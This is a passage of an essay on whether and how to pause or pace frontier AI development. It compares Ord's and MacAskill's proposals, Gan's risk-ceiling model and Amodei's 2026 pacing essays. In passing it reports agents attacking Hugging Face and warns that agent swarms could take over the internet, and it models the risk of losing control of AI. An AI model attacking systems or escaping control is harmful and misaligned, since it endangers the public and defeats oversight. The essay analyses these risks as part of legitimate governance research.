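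Other critics said that Bostrom paid too little attention to different ways of extending life. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would make a later launch better for existing people. In his basic model, if everyone could already expect to live 1,400 years, waiting would carry no excess hazard, and no launch risk would be acceptable while research could still reduce it. He added that if people could somehow become safe, both individually and as a civilisation, even a view that counts only the living would favour a much slower and more cautious pace.

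## Making the world safe first and leaving other choices open

If people could lower the yearly risk without locking in their values, they would not have to choose between a long, dangerous wait and an early commitment. Several proposals try to do this by settling only what safety requires. They range from Ord's plan, which could take centuries, to a two-week wait between one AI model and the next.

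### Security before reflection

Ord wants humanity to put protections against catastrophe in place first and leave the choice of its ultimate aims to the long reflection. The governments and institutions of the next few decades would have to choose those protections. The plan fails if they never reduce the risk, or if the protections restrict humanity's later choices too much.

The circularity objection is the worry that protections will decide too much. People want to reflect before they make irreversible choices, but they may have to make some of those choices to become safe enough to reflect. Suppose governments rely on AI systems to stop anyone from making weapons of mass destruction. Somebody has to decide whose orders the systems obey, which research counts as weapons research, and whether the systems protect digital minds as well as people. Whoever decides would rely on today's moral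 views, which the reflection is supposed to improve.

The strength of the objection depends on the kind of protection. Governments can stockpile vaccines or improve building ventilation without settling any deep moral question, and later governments can change course. By Ord's estimates, though, even if such measures removed all the risk from engineered pandemics and nuclear war, the chance of surviving a thousand years would rise only from 16% to 23%. About 70% of the remaining risk would come from AI, and whoever controls the most powerful AI could also settle the most about the future.

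A protection can still be worth having if it closes off many choices. Suppose it cuts existential risk from one in six to 1% per century, but permanently rules out part of the value that people could otherwise achieve. If the reflection lasts one century, the protection is worthwhile only if it rules out less than about 16% of that value. If the reflection lasts five centuries, the limit rises to about 58%, because an unprotected society would probably not survive that long. But people choosing a protection before they reflect can't tell how much value it rules out.

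### Viatopia

MacAskill now describes a broader goal than the long reflection. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he defines viatopia as an intermediate stage at which society is "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody yet knows what that future is. He compares a society at this stage to a teenager who gets a good education without knowing which career to choose. The long reflection that he and Ord promoted is one form viatopia could take, but he thinks there may be others. For example, a society might adopt some lasting laws or settle a few planets while people kept arguing about ethics, as long as those choices didn't put the best futures out of reach.

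MacAskill contrasts this goal with two older approaches. Utopians design an ideal society and aim for it, but their designs have tended to look terrible to later generations. The philosopher Karl Popper preferred piecemeal engineering, in which people fix the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill thinks this won't be enough during the transition to superintelligence, when many huge problems will arise at once and people will need some way to rank them.

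MacAskill borrows John Rawls's idea of "primary goods", the things rational people want whatever else they want, to describe what viatopia might contain. His equivalents for a whole society include material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, and very low catastrophic risk. He adds conditions that help a society choose its direction, such as keeping many futures possible and organising debate so that better arguments win over time. He also wants enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these structures.

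That last condition brings back the circularity objection, because people would have to entrench their procedures for debate before they knew whether the procedures were any good. If they entrenched a system that gave votes only to humans and later concluded that digital minds deserved votes too, they might find the system very hard to change.

The list also doesn't rank its goods. MacAskill criticises piecemeal engineering because it gives no guidance on whether to speed up AI for the sake of cures and abundance or slow it down for the sake of wisdom and security. Abundance and low risk are both on his list, so someone who accepts the whole list still faces the same question. He calls the list provisional and plans to say more in later essays, but he doesn't say in this essay who would decide when a society had reached viatopia.

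### A convention with a fixed starting point

A society trying to keep its options open may have little time to do so. According to Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. People would then face one hard-to-reverse decision after another about new weapons, AI-enabled autocracy, resources in space and digital beings.

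MacAskill sets out his plan for this period in *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, a research note Forethought published in January 2026. Experts would agree in advance on benchmarks that mark the start of the explosion, and a panel would judge when AI had reached them. The United States would promise beforehand that, at that point, it would pause frontier AI development for one month and host a convention to draft treaties. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and didn't steal AI models. MacAskill expects that the United States would still make the main decisions, much as it wrote most of the United Nations Charter.

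Only the pause and the meeting are fixed in advance. The delegates would settle some rules and could postpone other decisions as more questions came to light. If a month proved too short, they could extend the convention. They could also temporarily forbid anyone to claim resources in space, which would delay one kind of lock-in without halting AI. MacAskill thinks people would deliberate better at that stage than they can now, because they would understand the situation better and have more capable AI to help them.

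Putting off many decisions is harder than putting off one. If the delegates postponed ten questions, and each postponement independently had a 95% chance of holding, the chance that all ten held would be only about 60%.

The panel could also act too late. In Gan's version of the AI Futures Project's takeoff, keeping the existing systems running for a month would carry a risk of about 0.2% at the start and about 45% at the end. If the United States became far stronger than everyone else soon after the convention, it could also ignore the treaties. MacAskill replies that it might keep them anyway, or that the treaties could require any further AI development to happen in an international project. He presents the plan as unfinished work that he doesn't currently intend to pursue.

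In a companion note that Forethought summarises, MacAskill suggests that international projects should limit only AI's most dangerous abilities, particularly doing AI research, and promote useful ones such as forecasting and ethical deliberation. He is unsure whether engineers can separate the dangerous abilities from the useful ones. If they can, a pause could reduce the danger without slowing moral inquiry.

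### A risk ceiling and a deadline

A regulator could fix still less, and limit only how dangerous AI development becomes and how long it takes. In Gan's model, from November 2026, a regulator must make two promises without knowing how productive safety research is. The first is to cap the monthly hazard of irreversibly losing control of AI. The second is that no stage of AI development will arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival country would need about a year to catch up.

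In Gan's main scenario, the ceiling is 4.92% a month for three companies together. Let *c* be that ceiling, *h*₁ the monthly hazard of running the final system without any protection, and *m* the fastest monthly rate at which research can lower the hazard. The shortest time in which developers can comply is

ln(*h*₁/*c*)/*m*.

Since *h*₁ is 57 times the ceiling, safety research has to halve the hazard almost six times. Even if developers put all their computing power into safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so they need at least 17.2 months. They have 30 months before the deadline, which is the 18 months that development takes at full speed plus the 12 months of permitted delay. But if research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, they need more than 30 months, and no plan can keep both promises.

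Gan proposes a plan that comes close to this limit. Developers first spend a year on safety research alone. Their computing power quadruples during that year, so they can then follow their original development path with an eighth of it instead of half, and devote the rest to safety. Every stage of development arrives exactly a year late.

This plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as Gan assumes, a figure Gan calls the productivity bound. At that bound, the total risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. To achieve this reduction, customers must go without AI services until month 30, so they lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have received over five years. If productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 times the assumed level, Gan doesn't know whether any plan would work.

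The low total risk depends on the whole plan. Developers who ran exactly at the ceiling for 30 months would face a 77% risk, slightly more than at full speed. Without a deadline, developers who obeyed the ceiling could also take much longer. In one of Gan's simulations, they finish about two years late if safety research is half as productive as assumed, and more than four years late if it is a quarter as productive.

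Most of these inputs are judgements. The length and risk of the takeoff, the number of companies and the year's delay come from the AI Futures Project's illustration. Gan fitted the productivity of safety research to the same illustration by treating its 40% risk under regulation as the result of a 12-month pause. Gan assumed the equal split between state and transition risk and the doubling of computing power every six months. If the full-speed risk were 25% or 5% instead of 75%, the limits of 0.57 and 0.69 would stay the same, because Gan would lower the ceiling in proportion.

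The results are more sensitive to whether safety lessons from weaker systems still apply to stronger ones. If half of that knowledge lost its value as systems became stronger, the plan would work only if safety research were more productive than Gan assumes. The model covers danger only until AI surpasses top human experts at nearly all mental work, so the 8% leaves out any risk during a reflection that begins afterwards.

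#### Pauses that teach nothing

During a pause, the state risk from existing systems continues. If developers learn nothing about safety in the meantime and then resume the same path at the same speed, they still face all the original danger. In that case, a pause of *d* months adds *d* times the monthly state risk to the total hazard.

A year's pause of this kind at the start of Gan's scenario would raise the total risk from 75% to just under 76%. The same pause around month 13, when the existing systems are about ten times as dangerous, would raise it to about 81%.

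The exception is when computing power keeps growing during the pause, because developers can then move faster when they resume and spend less time at each dangerous level. In the scenario, a year's pause at the start would then lower the risk by almost five percentage points even if nobody learned anything, while a pause that began after month 12.8 would raise it. The early benefit depends on faster development not making each step more dangerous. If developers make more mistakes when they rush, the faster development after a pause could do more harm than the pause prevented.

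### The pacing debate in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent the time on safety. He had come to this view because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

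Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little from models that weak. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Gan's model gives this some support. In it, if safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff and half of what researchers learn early on loses its value, the best time to begin a year's pause is about nine months into the takeoff.

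As a rough estimate from Gan's numbers, one extra year at the start of the takeoff would also cut the risk from 75% to 40%, and two would cut it to about 18%, if safety research continued at its usual pace while everything else stood still. The first result is built into the model, and the second assumes that researchers would learn as much in the second year as in the first.

Amodei asked for outside evaluators in every AI company, coordination between companies in democracies, and eventually coordination with authoritarian states. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his condition that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

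On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed principles for legislation and rejected "stopping or pausing AI development" as infeasible and undesirable. One proposed rule would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successors. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the rule would exempt safety work. He would also let regulators block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety, but he didn't specify the thresholds.

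*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which Amodei said could get longer over time. The company also postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei presents these steps as experiments, so the company could drop them.

These measures would gain much less than a year. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout the takeoff, and the postponed training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. By Gan's arithmetic, two extra months at the start would lower the risk from 75% to about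 69%.

Lifland welcomes the waiting periods but thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he expects such a slowdown to require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate the agreement. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. Amodei's worry about authoritarian states would not apply to such a pause, but his belief that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely would still apply.

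Others want a halt that lasts as long as the danger does. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compares several paths for AI and finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all but one, in which countries build the means to halt dangerous AI work and then halt it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty to stop dangerous advances until development can proceed without catastrophic risk, while people keep using today's safe systems. Such a halt has no fixed length, so it could last as long as a long reflection and face the same problems of enforcement and decay. Somebody would also have to decide when the danger was over.

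US Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A later Congress could repeal such a law, so the ban might not be permanent.

### What a year or two can settle

A two-year pause is one five-hundredth the length of a thousand-year reflection, and it would probably improve safety much more than moral knowledge. At the productivity Gan assumes, two years of safety research at its usual pace would remove 87% of the later hazard. In the earlier illustration of the stopping rule, where deliberation closes 1% of the remaining gap each year, two years would raise the value of the final choice only from 30% to 31%. If AI made deliberation ten times as fast, the value would reach 43%, still far below what people could achieve by waiting longer.

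Two years may be enough to agree on procedures. Governments could decide who may give orders to military AI, set expiry dates for emergency powers, and ban claims to other star systems until a later conference. They could give digital minds some provisional protection without deciding whether those minds are conscious. Amodei hopes that slower progress will also give the public more time to discuss how society should use AI.

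Two years is too short to find out whether people who start from different moral views would come to agree, or whether their agreement would hold up under the next generation's criticism. A deadline also gives negotiators a reason to accept whatever compromise is available. The delegates who wrote the American constitution in 1787 took less than four months and created procedures the country still uses. They also harmed enslaved people by postponing a moral question. To keep the southern states on board, they barred Congress from ending the import of enslaved people before 1808.

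Governments could try to build a long reflection from a series of short, renewable pauses. If every two-year pause had a 95% chance of renewal, the series would have only about an 8% chance of lasting a century. For a 90% chance, each renewal would have to be about 99.8% certain. A country that paused alone could not keep renewing for nearly that long, because the AI Futures Project estimates that its rival would catch up in about a year.
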